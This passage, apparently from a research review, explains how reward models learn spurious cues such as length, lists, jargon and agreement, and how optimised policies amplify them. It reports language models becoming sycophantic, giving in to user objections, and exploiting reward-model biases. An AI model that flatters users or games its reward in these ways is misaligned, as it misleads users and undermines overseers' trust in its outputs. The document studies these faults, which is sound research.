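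The researchers also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers to real user prompts, they calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this measure with the reward. The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in size. However, answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended to score higher with all five reward models, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

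Fein and colleagues interpret this as a reward for familiar phrasing, which reward models could have learned from these language models' answers in preference data. That cannot fully explain the correlation, because DeBERTa also shows it and came out before Qwen2.5. Such answers may be better, or they may share another property that reward models favour. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it does not hold content fixed.

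### Do reward models go further than raters?

The audit compares reward models with correct answers. Testing whether the models favour a cue more than people do requires human judgements of the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected these in the 2025 experiment described above, in which GPT-4o added a cue to an answer and then removed it.

The study tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the 2024 Skywork preference collection. It used questions from Chatbot Arena to test for length, lists and jargon, and research questions about language processing to test for vagueness. It also tested three general language models as judges by asking each which of two answers was better.

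Their two main measures are skew and miscalibration. Write y⁺ for the version of an answer with more of the cue and y⁻ for the version with less. Then

skew = the share of pairs in which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻),

miscalibration = the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of raters choose different versions.

A reward model's skew should match the share of pairs in which people choose y⁺, and its miscalibration should be zero. Miscalibration can be much larger than the difference in skew. If a reward model picks the longer version in 60 pairs out of 100 and raters do so in 34, the difference in skew is 26 points. Miscalibration can range from 26%, if the model also picks the longer version in all 34 of the raters' pairs, to 94%, if the two sets do not overlap.

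On average, the reward models chose the version with more of the cue in over 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the majority of raters in 39.4%. The averages conceal large differences between cues:

- **Length.** The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and raters in 33.7%.
- **Lists.** The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and raters did so about equally often. Miscalibration was only about 15%.
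- **Jargon.** The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and raters in 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50%.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than raters did. Miscalibration was again above 50%.
- **Sycophancy.** The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than the raters, who were evenly split. Miscalibration was 40.6%.

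The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, whereas raters strongly disliked it. Lists had by far the highest skew, but raters liked them just as much, so the skew alone is not a fault. The language models that acted as judges differed from the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A finding about one kind of automated judge may therefore not hold for another.

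Miscalibration is a less reliable measure than it appears, because the raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report the agreement among the three raters of each pair, scoring a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The study's raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, compared with 77.3% on jargon, 80.7% on lists and 85.7% on vagueness.

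For length and sycophancy, the raters' majority choice on any single pair is largely noise. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it, so the 40.6% disagreement rate for sycophancy is not evidence of a fault. The vagueness result is much stronger, because the raters mostly agreed and the reward models still preferred the other response in over half the pairs. The difference in skew for length is also reliable. Random errors would push the raters' rate of choosing the longer version towards 50%, yet they chose it only about a third of the time.

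The correlations show the same pattern. Across the five cues, the average correlation between having more of a cue and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for the raters. The raters' average is close to zero partly because they liked lists but disliked jargon and padding, and these opposite preferences cancel out.

Part of the gap may come from the labels used in training. The reward models learned from the Skywork labels, while the raters in this experiment were different people working under stricter instructions. The Skywork labels slightly favoured jargon, at 54.4%, which is closer to the reward models' 47.5% than to the raters' 20.9%. On this cue, the reward models may have reproduced their training labels fairly well, and the gap may come from a difference between those labels and careful human judgement. Training a new reward model on the raters' own choices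 would test this, but 100 pairs per cue are far too few.

The two studies' results on length also appear to conflict. The 2024 Skywork models favoured longer answers in this experiment, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 models penalised padding in the audit by Fein and colleagues. The difference may come from the newer training data or from the questions, since one study used everyday questions from Chatbot Arena and the other used school maths. Nobody has run both generations of models on both tests.

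### Are exaggerated cues a fair test?

Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the cues. In their jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight is rewritten with terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". A rater who rejects that sentence might still like a few technical terms. A reward model has probably seen little text like this in training, so its score may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary answers. The gap between reward models and raters could be smaller when the cue is mild.

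The vagueness test has another problem, because its pairs differ in content. The researchers produced the more specific answer by telling GPT-4o to go deeper into the most relevant point while keeping the length roughly the same. That answer contains information the vague one lacks, so raters had good reason to prefer it. A reward model that scores the vague answer higher still makes a serious error, but the error is failing to recognise useful content, and vagueness is not a spurious feature in the sense used here. Three of the researchers also judged these pairs themselves, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was looking for, which may have made their verdicts more uniform.

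Exaggerating a cue is still useful because a large change makes its effect easier to detect. Optimisation can also lead a policy to produce answers with far more of a cue than the training data contained. If the reward model scores such answers highly, that error matters even if the model scores ordinary answers accurately.

However, the exaggerated answers in a test may not resemble those that a policy would learn to write. GPT-4o has its own style of padding, and a reward model might penalise that style but reward another. The choice of test made a large difference in maths. Deliberately padding the correct solution lowered reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by up to 25 percentage points, while ordinary differences in length had almost no effect on the newer models' scores. Adding padding gradually would show where the penalty begins, but neither study did this.

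## Why does training pick up these cues, and would more data remove them?

Training gives weight to a cue when the cue helps predict people's choices beyond what the model can predict from the features that make an answer good. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of that weight more precise but does not remove the weight. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model. An important exception is that a correlation between length and quality is not enough by itself to make a fully trained model reward length.

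### How a cue gains weight

Moya and colleagues study a log-linear policy, whose probability of writing an answer is proportional to exp(θ · φ). Here φ lists the answer's features, both core (causal) and spurious, and θ holds a weight for each one. The policy learns through DPO, so the loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(β θ̃ · Δφ),

where Δφ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and θ̃ is the change in the weights since the reference policy. A reward model that adds up weighted features has the same loss with β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the derivation covers both.

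Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of Δφ. The strength of the push is β times the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer winning. Before training, that probability is ½ for every pair, so the average first push is

(β/2) μ, where μ is the average of Δφ.

If the chosen answers are longer on average, the first training step raises the reward model's weight on length, even if people chose those answers for their content.

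Pairs push less as the model learns to predict them. While the score gaps are small, the probability given to the rejected answer is about ½ − (β/4) θ̃ · Δφ, and the average push becomes

(β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ̃.

Σ is the average of Δφ Δφᵀ, a matrix that records how much each feature difference varies and how the differences vary together. The weights settle where the two terms balance:

Σθ̃ = (2/β) μ.

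Take one core feature and one cue, with β = 1, a variance of 1 for each and a covariance of 0.5 between them. Suppose the chosen answer has 0.04 more of the core feature on average, and m more of the cue. Solving the equation gives

core weight = (8/3)(0.04 − 0.5m),

cue weight = (8/3)(m − 0.02).

| Average cue difference (m) | Core weight | Cue weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.107 | −0.053 |
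| 0.02 | 0.080 | 0 |

In the formula, the cue weight depends on the average difference in the cue, m, and on the cue's correlation with the core feature, which contributes the −0.02.

With m = 0, chosen and rejected answers have equal amounts of the cue on average, yet the cue gets a negative weight. Suppose the cue is length. Better answers tend to be longer in these data, and people tend to choose better answers, so the chosen answers should be somewhat longer on average. Because they are not, the model fits the data by penalising length. A developer who equalises the average length of chosen and rejected answers, but leaves the correlation between length and quality in place, can therefore produce a reward model that penalises length. This could be one origin of the penalty on padded maths solutions that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models, although their audit does not test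 it.

### When the weight cancels

Moya and colleagues conclude that the cue weight is "generically" nonzero if either the average cue difference or the correlation with core features is nonzero. In mathematics, "generically" allows exceptions, but only ones as unlikely as hitting one exact point on a line by chance. The case m = 0.02, where the cue weight is exactly 0, is one such exception.

But m depends on people's choices and the covariance between features, not on chance. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend only on the core feature, with a true weight of 0.08. For small weights, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers in any feature is half the true weight times that feature's covariance with the core feature. That gives ½ × 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 for the core feature and ½ × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.02 for the cue. At exactly these values, the cue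 weight cancels to zero.

The same holds for any number of features. If θ* is the vector of true weights, Bradley-Terry choices give μ ≈ ½Σθ*. Substituting this into Σθ̃ = (2/β) μ gives θ̃ = θ*/β, so every feature that people ignore gets zero weight. Even without the small-gap approximation, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to unlimited choices recovers the true weights, provided that the features include everything people respond to and no feature is an exact combination of the others.

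Moya and colleagues assume that the true weights of spurious features are zero, so this case fits their set-up. They mention in their proof that the two channels can cancel exactly, but they treat this as a rare coincidence and do not point out that Bradley-Terry choices produce it. They write that the theory does not require the Bradley-Terry model because it uses only averages and covariances. That is true, but when people choose according to that model, the averages take the values that make the two channels cancel.

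In one simulation, Moya and colleagues used five core and five spurious features, 10,000 pairs, and Bradley-Terry labels that depended only on the core features. The spurious weights rose above the level that the formula predicts, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. The researchers attribute the remaining excess to score gaps that had grown too large for the approximation, though unfinished training would also leave the weights too high.

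In the worked example with m = 0.02, the first step raises the cue weight half as much as the core weight because it follows the averages and ignores the correlation. If training continues in small steps, the cue weight climbs to about 0.015, when the core weight is 0.049, and then falls back towards zero. Stopping at the peak would leave a model that rewards the cue, even though the raters ignored it and the data were enough to show this.

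In DPO, even complete cancellation only prevents training from adding weight to the cue, so any weight the reference policy already had on it remains.

### What breaks the cancellation

Real preference data probably never meet the conditions exactly, most obviously because raters respond to the cue. If they give the core feature a weight of 0.067 and the cue a weight of 0.027, the average cue difference is 0.03, and training recovers both weights. The model then reproduces the raters' preference for the cue, as it may do with lists.

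A model can also learn to give a cue weight when raters ignore that cue entirely, if the model captures the core features only partly. Suppose the core feature is factual accuracy, and the model's estimate of accuracy equals the true value plus noise with a variance of 1. The average differences stay at 0.04 and 0.02, but the estimated accuracy now has a variance of 2. The weight on the core feature falls from 0.080 to about 0.034, and the weight on the cue rises from 0 to about 0.023. The cue gains weight because it carries some information about accuracy that the noisy estimate misses.

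This departure probably matters for reward models. A reward model may lack the knowledge to check a medical claim, but it can easily detect a confident tone. If confident answers are more often correct in the training data, giving weight to tone improves the model's predictions on such answers, but it also raises the scores of confident answers that are false.

The effect of rater mistakes depends on their cause. If raters pick the wrong answer at random in an extra 10% of pairs, both averages shrink by a fifth, to 0.032 and 0.016. The core weight falls to 0.064 and the cue weight stays at 0. If mistakes become more common as the difference in length grows, perhaps because raters skim long answers, the two averages generally shrink by different factors. The cue weight then becomes either positive or negative.

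Finally, a cue and a core feature may always vary together, like content and length in the earlier example. Moya and colleagues simulate a reward model in this case. A core feature and the spurious feature each differ by one unit in one type of training pair, and neither differs in any other type. Their true weights are 0.1 and 0, respectively. Gradient descent starts both weights at zero and changes them by the same amount at every step, so with enough data each ends at 0.05, half the total.

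### What more data can and cannot fix

More preference pairs reduce estimation error, the difference between the weights that a model learns from a limited sample and the weights it would learn from unlimited data of the same kind. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance after deployment into two parts:

loss of performance = shift term + estimation term.

The estimation term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so four times as much data halves it. The shift term does not depend on n, because it measures the difference between the best weights for deployment and the weights that unlimited training data would give.

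More data helps with some problems. In the experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar described earlier, a strong correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following made it harder to learn how much each contributed to the preferences. More pairs could make this easier if the model represents both qualities well, because even at a correlation of 0.9, some pairs have one response that is more truthful and another that follows instructions better. More pairs would not remove a bias that the raters share, or supply an estimate of accuracy that the model cannot compute.

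Moya and colleagues provide the best demonstration of the lasting error. They trained a small neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, then tested it on pairs in which the spurious features favored the wrong choice. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% regardless of the amount of training data, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The settings of this experiment explain the result. Simulated Bradley-Terry choices depended on each item's hidden quality. The network received ten core features, each equal to the quality plus noise as large as the usual variation in quality, and a shortcut that rose by six units for each unit of quality, with noise of only 0.15. Averaging the ten core features would estimate quality with an error of about 0.32 if their noise is independent, whereas the shortcut alone has an error of about 0.025. The shortcut was the best evidence of quality in the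 training data, and more data could only confirm that. The experiment is therefore an extreme example of partly captured core features.

In a linear experiment with up to 50,000 pairs, accuracy stayed just below 50% when the spurious features changed sign, a result that is harder to interpret. The labels depended only on the core features, which the model could observe directly, so a large enough sample should have brought the spurious weights to zero. The fit capped the overall size of the weights, which can leave some weight on the spurious features. But if the listed correlation of 0.75 is between the spurious and core features, the cap alone should leave accuracy above 50%, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

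Whether a spurious weight does harm depends on how the cue is distributed after training. If the core features behave as before, the average log-likelihood of people's choices changes by approximately

(β/2) × cue weight × (new average cue difference − old average cue difference).

Relying on the cue does no harm if it goes with better answers as often as it did in training. In the worked example with m = 0.03, the preferred answer leads by an average of 0.0035 points, and the cue contributes 0.0008 of that. If the cue reverses, so that the preferred answer has 0.03 less of it, the lead falls by almost half, to 0.0019. If the cue becomes an even better sign of quality, the lead grows.

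A reward model that relies on a spurious cue can pass every test on data like its training set and still fail on data where the cue no longer accompanies quality. Training a policy on the reward model's scores can produce such data, because the policy can add the cue without adding the quality. To reduce the weight the reward model gives the cue, a developer has to change the kind of data, for instance by adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue, a method Moya and colleagues call tie training.

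### Easy features have a head start

The formula for the settled weights assumes the features are already available, but a neural network has to learn to extract them from text. It may learn to detect length or tone almost immediately but need much more training to tell whether an argument is valid. Earlier studies of image and text classifiers found that gradient descent tends to fit easier features first. Those features then predict most of the training labels, so little error remains from which the network can learn harder ones.

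Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether something similar happens in reinforcement learning, using controlled synthetic and natural-language tasks. They found that a policy was more likely to use a feature that was easy to extract from the model after pre-training. The amount of evidence for or against the feature in the fine-tuning data also mattered. Their models are old, and the experiments concern the policy rather than the reward model, but the idea helps explain why cues can persist even when the data no longer appears to support them.

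The worked example can also cover a cue that is easier to learn than the core feature because the network represents it more strongly. Suppose the network triples the scale of the cue while raters still ignore it. The first training step then changes the cue's weight by three times as much, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect on the score, so the cue's influence after that step is nine times as large. It becomes 4.5 times the core feature's influence instead of half. Complete training would still reduce the cue's influence to zero, but it would have much more influence to remove, and developers often train on preference data for only one pass.

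Moya and colleagues' experiment meets several of these conditions. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO for one pass through 5,000 choices between two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and the amenities that suited the guest. The building's age, lobby size, number of employees and street number correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's overall value. The model could therefore choose a hotel by weighing several relevant facts against the guest's needs or by using just one of these numbers.

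The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with value, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Since accuracy stayed above 50% in the reversed test, the model had also learned something about the relevant facts. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error came from how easy the irrelevant details were to learn, from the single training pass, or from the nearly perfect correlation.

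A stronger spurious correlation in training does not always make a model worse. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods on synthetic datasets in which the degree of spuriousness was either 10% or 90%. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates good answers, and DPO and KTO, which learn from both good and bad answers. The tasks covered maths, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document.

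Performance often fell when the spurious correlation was stronger, but not always. The two preference methods were relatively robust in maths, while supervised fine-tuning did better on the tasks that required more context. The effect of a spurious correlation therefore depends on the task and the training method as well as on its strength. Two levels of strength are too few to show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as the correlation gets stronger.

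### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

So far, the cue has been visible in the training pairs. But Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO can make a model more sycophantic even when the chosen answers agree with the user no more than the rejected ones do.

Blank and colleagues examined OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. The 7-billion-parameter version switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). The rate stayed about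 the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

In almost half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model is generally better, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

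They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so a difference in general ability could produce the same pattern. Swapping the labels shows that the direction of the comparison matters, but it also reverses the difference in ability.

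Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as large an increase as DPO. The model therefore seems to learn mainly from how the two teachers differ, not just from imitating the more sycophantic one.

The training pairs give little sign of this. Only 4% contain a conversation of more than one turn, and none shows a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. A language model scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's stance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chosen answers scored 0.010 lower than rejected ones on average. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's claim, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. By this measure, the data train a model to agree with users when they are right and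 correct them when they are wrong.

The two-channel theory does not directly cover this case, because it assumes a fixed list of features measurable in the training pairs. A possible explanation is that DPO shifts the model towards whatever makes the large teacher's text more likely than the small teacher's. This could include a general tendency to comply with the user, which has small effects on thousands of ordinary answers and becomes sycophancy only when a user objects. Several of the test's objections are instructions, such as "Correct yourself", so a model that follows instructions more readily may also give in more readily. Blank and colleagues did not isolate this tendency.

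The pairs are already almost balanced by agreement, and few of them reward endorsing a false claim, so rebalancing them or removing the few would change the data little. Blank and colleagues tried a less direct filter, which compares the difference between the network's internal representations of two answers with the change that DPO made to the network's behaviour. In earlier work on a different fault, removing the 30,000 pairs that the filter ranked highest had eliminated 63% of the unwanted behaviour, but removing as many as 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3. A random sample of about 75,000 of the large-versus-small pairs was enough to reach the full DPO model's rate of sycophancy, so the data left after filtering still contained more than enough of the signal.

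Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. Their results give some support to the second option, since pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from 23 models raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset did. In Tülu 3, another open model trained on pairs that a judge had selected, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO, but it more than doubled when the researchers replaced those answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models. Developers can also measure how the trained model responds to objections, even if they haven't found the cause in the data.

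Human choices may not spread a trait this way. When one teacher writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, every difference between the teachers predicts the label. People usually compare answers from a mixture of models, and sometimes two answers from the same model, so most such differences should partly cancel. The experiments also used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured only one kind of sycophancy.

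In human data, the pressure towards agreement is easier to see but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined choices from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs showed no difference, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that learned a single weight for agreement from such data would reward agreeing with users who are wrong because people preferred agreement with users who were right.

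Preference training may also be blamed too much for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training on three sycophancy benchmarks and found that much of the sycophancy was already present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Preference training often changed it little or not at all. In each model family, the four most sycophantic datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. These results may differ from OLMo 3's jump from 12% to 32% because the tests measure different things. A model can resist flattering a user's opinions and still give in when the user flatly contradicts it. The preference data may also explain the difference, as the opposite results for the two versions of Tülu 3 suggest.

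## What does a policy do with a reward model's biases?

A policy trained to score well writes more of whatever raises the score, so a small bias in a reward model can become obvious in the policy's answers. The clearest evidence is about length. In experiments from 2023, reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of answers on one dataset, and most of the gain in reward came from the extra length. Sycophancy is harder to trace to the reward model, because language models already show some of it before preference training begins.

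### How far a cue moves

The formula for the optimal policy, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), shows how far a given bias can push the answers. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution. Let z be an answer's length in standard deviations above or below the average, and let the reward model add w points for each standard deviation. If length is independent of everything else that affects the score, the optimal policy's distribution of z is proportional to

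exp(−z²/2) · exp(wz/β) ∝ exp(−(z − w/β)²/2).

This is the original bell curve moved by w/β, with the same spread.

If a reward model has a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on length, and β = 0.5, optimisation raises quality by two standard deviations and length by one. The average answer is then longer than 84% of what the reference policy would write, although length explains only a fifth of the variance in the score (0.25 out of 1.25). This happens because the shift is proportional to the weight, while the variance explained is proportional to the weight squared. A cue with a tenth of the weight of quality explains about 1% of the variance but shifts a tenth as far as quality does.

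A cue can also move without any weight of its own. If length and quality have a correlation of ρ among the reference policy's answers, length shifts by

(w_length + ρ · w_quality) / β.

If the reward model puts a weight of 1 on quality and none on length, then with ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, length still grows by one standard deviation, because better answers tend to be longer. Longer answers after training therefore do not by themselves show that the reward model favours length.

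If a cue is either present or absent, as a list is, a reward bonus of w for the cue makes optimisation multiply the odds of it appearing by exp(w/β). Raising the share of answers with lists from 8% to 50% requires multiplying the odds by 11.5. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.24 points is enough. That bonus corresponds to raters choosing the answer with the list 56% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal.

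Best-of-N produces a similar drift. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5, the best of 50 answers scores on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which again amounts to about two standard deviations of quality and one of length. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on best-of-N's KL divergence from the reference policy. For N = 50 the bound is 2.9, while the optimal policy with the same shifts has a divergence of 2.5.

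Halving the KL penalty β doubles both shifts, but best-of-N would have to sample well over 100,000 answers per prompt to double them.

In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and a reward model may stop rewarding length once answers become very long. The formula therefore gives the direction and rough scale of the drift, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it occurs.

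### Length: how much of the gain was real?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The first dataset, WebGPT, contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions to make one better than the other.

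To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content entirely:

1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

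| Dataset | Length before (tokens) | Length after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low, because the trained policy's answers were so much longer than the starting model's that few groups contained both. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure rose to 15%, though length still accounted for most of the gain.

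Judged by win rate, the learned reward models did only about as well as a formula that counts tokens. Automated judges often favor long answers, which cannot fully explain this result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When the researchers removed its KL penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. Length-only training may therefore have improved the answers in ways that its reward did not measure.

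Further experiments point to the reward model as the main source of the growth in length. Within sets of eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72, even though the longer answer was the chosen one in only 55.7% of the dataset's pairs. Adjusting PPO, for example with a stronger KL penalty or by discarding long answers, often reduced the growth but never stopped it. But when Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference pairs by length, the policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 and beat the standard PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. Balancing the RLCD pairs had less effect. Length and reward still had a correlation of 0.62, and the answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

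These figures are for reward models from 2023. In the 2026 audit by Fein and colleagues, newer reward models showed correlations of at most 0.13 between length and score for answers to the same open-ended instruction. A weak preference can still matter under strong optimisation. At β = 0.02, a weight of 0.02 points per standard deviation of length would lengthen the optimal policy's answers by one standard deviation.

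### Why averaging several reward models only partly helps

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining the language model T5 five times, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the models in each group of 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

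On a summarisation task, averaging the scores of five separately pretrained reward models raised best-of-N's win rate against the starting policy to 90%, from 85.3% with a typical single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but averaging also did better when a separate language model was the judge.

Some habits survived the averaging:

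- **Lists.** The share of assistant answers in a list format rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference data.
- **Length.** Summaries doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source also doubled.

Averaging the rewards from several models also averages the weights they give each cue. This reduces the effect of differences between the models, but a preference they all share stays at full strength. Optimisation also leads the policy towards answers unlike any in the training data, where the reward models can all be wrong in the same direction, so comparing their scores may not reveal the error.

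The origin of the preference for lists is less clear. Lists were about equally common in chosen and rejected answers in the training data, so a simple count would not have revealed a bias. The reward models may have rewarded another property that often accompanies lists, or learned to reward lists themselves because of their association with that property.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work on the problem. Researchers have reduced the resources ensembles need by sharing most of the network between members, averaged the parameters of several reward models, and combined specialised networks within one model. None of these methods by itself changes the preference labels, so a bias present throughout the labels can remain.

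Such drift can occur even when the reward is not learned from human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a summariser on a reward for factual consistency, learned from examples labelled for whether one text supports another. The summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so it can score well while giving the reader less information.

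The same reasoning applies to rubrics, in which a language model checks an answer against a written list of criteria. If longer answers satisfy more of the criteria, training rewards the policy for writing more. A rubric can reduce the drift only if its criteria also penalize unnecessary length.

### When does optimisation increase agreement?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that such regressions come from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the theory, but a company's account of one release is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment that changes only the preference signal and compares the resulting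 models.

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimising a reward makes a policy agree with false claims more often. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with a user's false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers and m₀ the average over the rest. The optimal policy agrees with a probability of

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimisation, this condition holds when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few very persuasive answers can determine whether agreement increases.

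A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still produce a sycophantic policy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and 10% are so well written that they score 3. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.3 for agreeing answers. The policy's rate of agreement falls to 45% at β = 2 but rises to 85% at β = 0.5. Best-of-N sampling shows the same reversal, with agreement at 30% for the best of two answers and 92% for the best of 50.

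Under the formula, a moderate difference between m₁ and m₀ has little effect if the reference policy almost never agrees with a false claim, because there is almost no agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues trace the average reward gap back to the raters. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections when their average log odds of beating a correction are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of them beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

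To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then applied best-of-N to another model's ordinary answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory, but the test is not demanding, because they used the same kind of score to sort the prompts and to select the answers. The result also implies that optimisation can make a policy less sycophantic on most prompts. The overall effect depends on how strong the two tendencies are and which prompts users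 send.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀)).

In the example at β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.86 points returns agreement from 85% to the original 50%. The resulting policy is the closest to what training would have produced without the penalty, among all policies that agree no more than the reference policy does. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the reference policy already had.

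Applying this penalty requires a detector that recognises both false claims and agreement with them, including agreement through selective framing. A policy optimised with the penalty may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one penalty for all false claims. They did not test either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar agreement signal.

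### Which habits come from the reward model?

Optimising against the same reward model in two ways can move a bias in opposite directions. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling with the reward model used to train Claude 2, the answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise texts that the user said they liked. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, so the reward model alone does not determine the direction of change.

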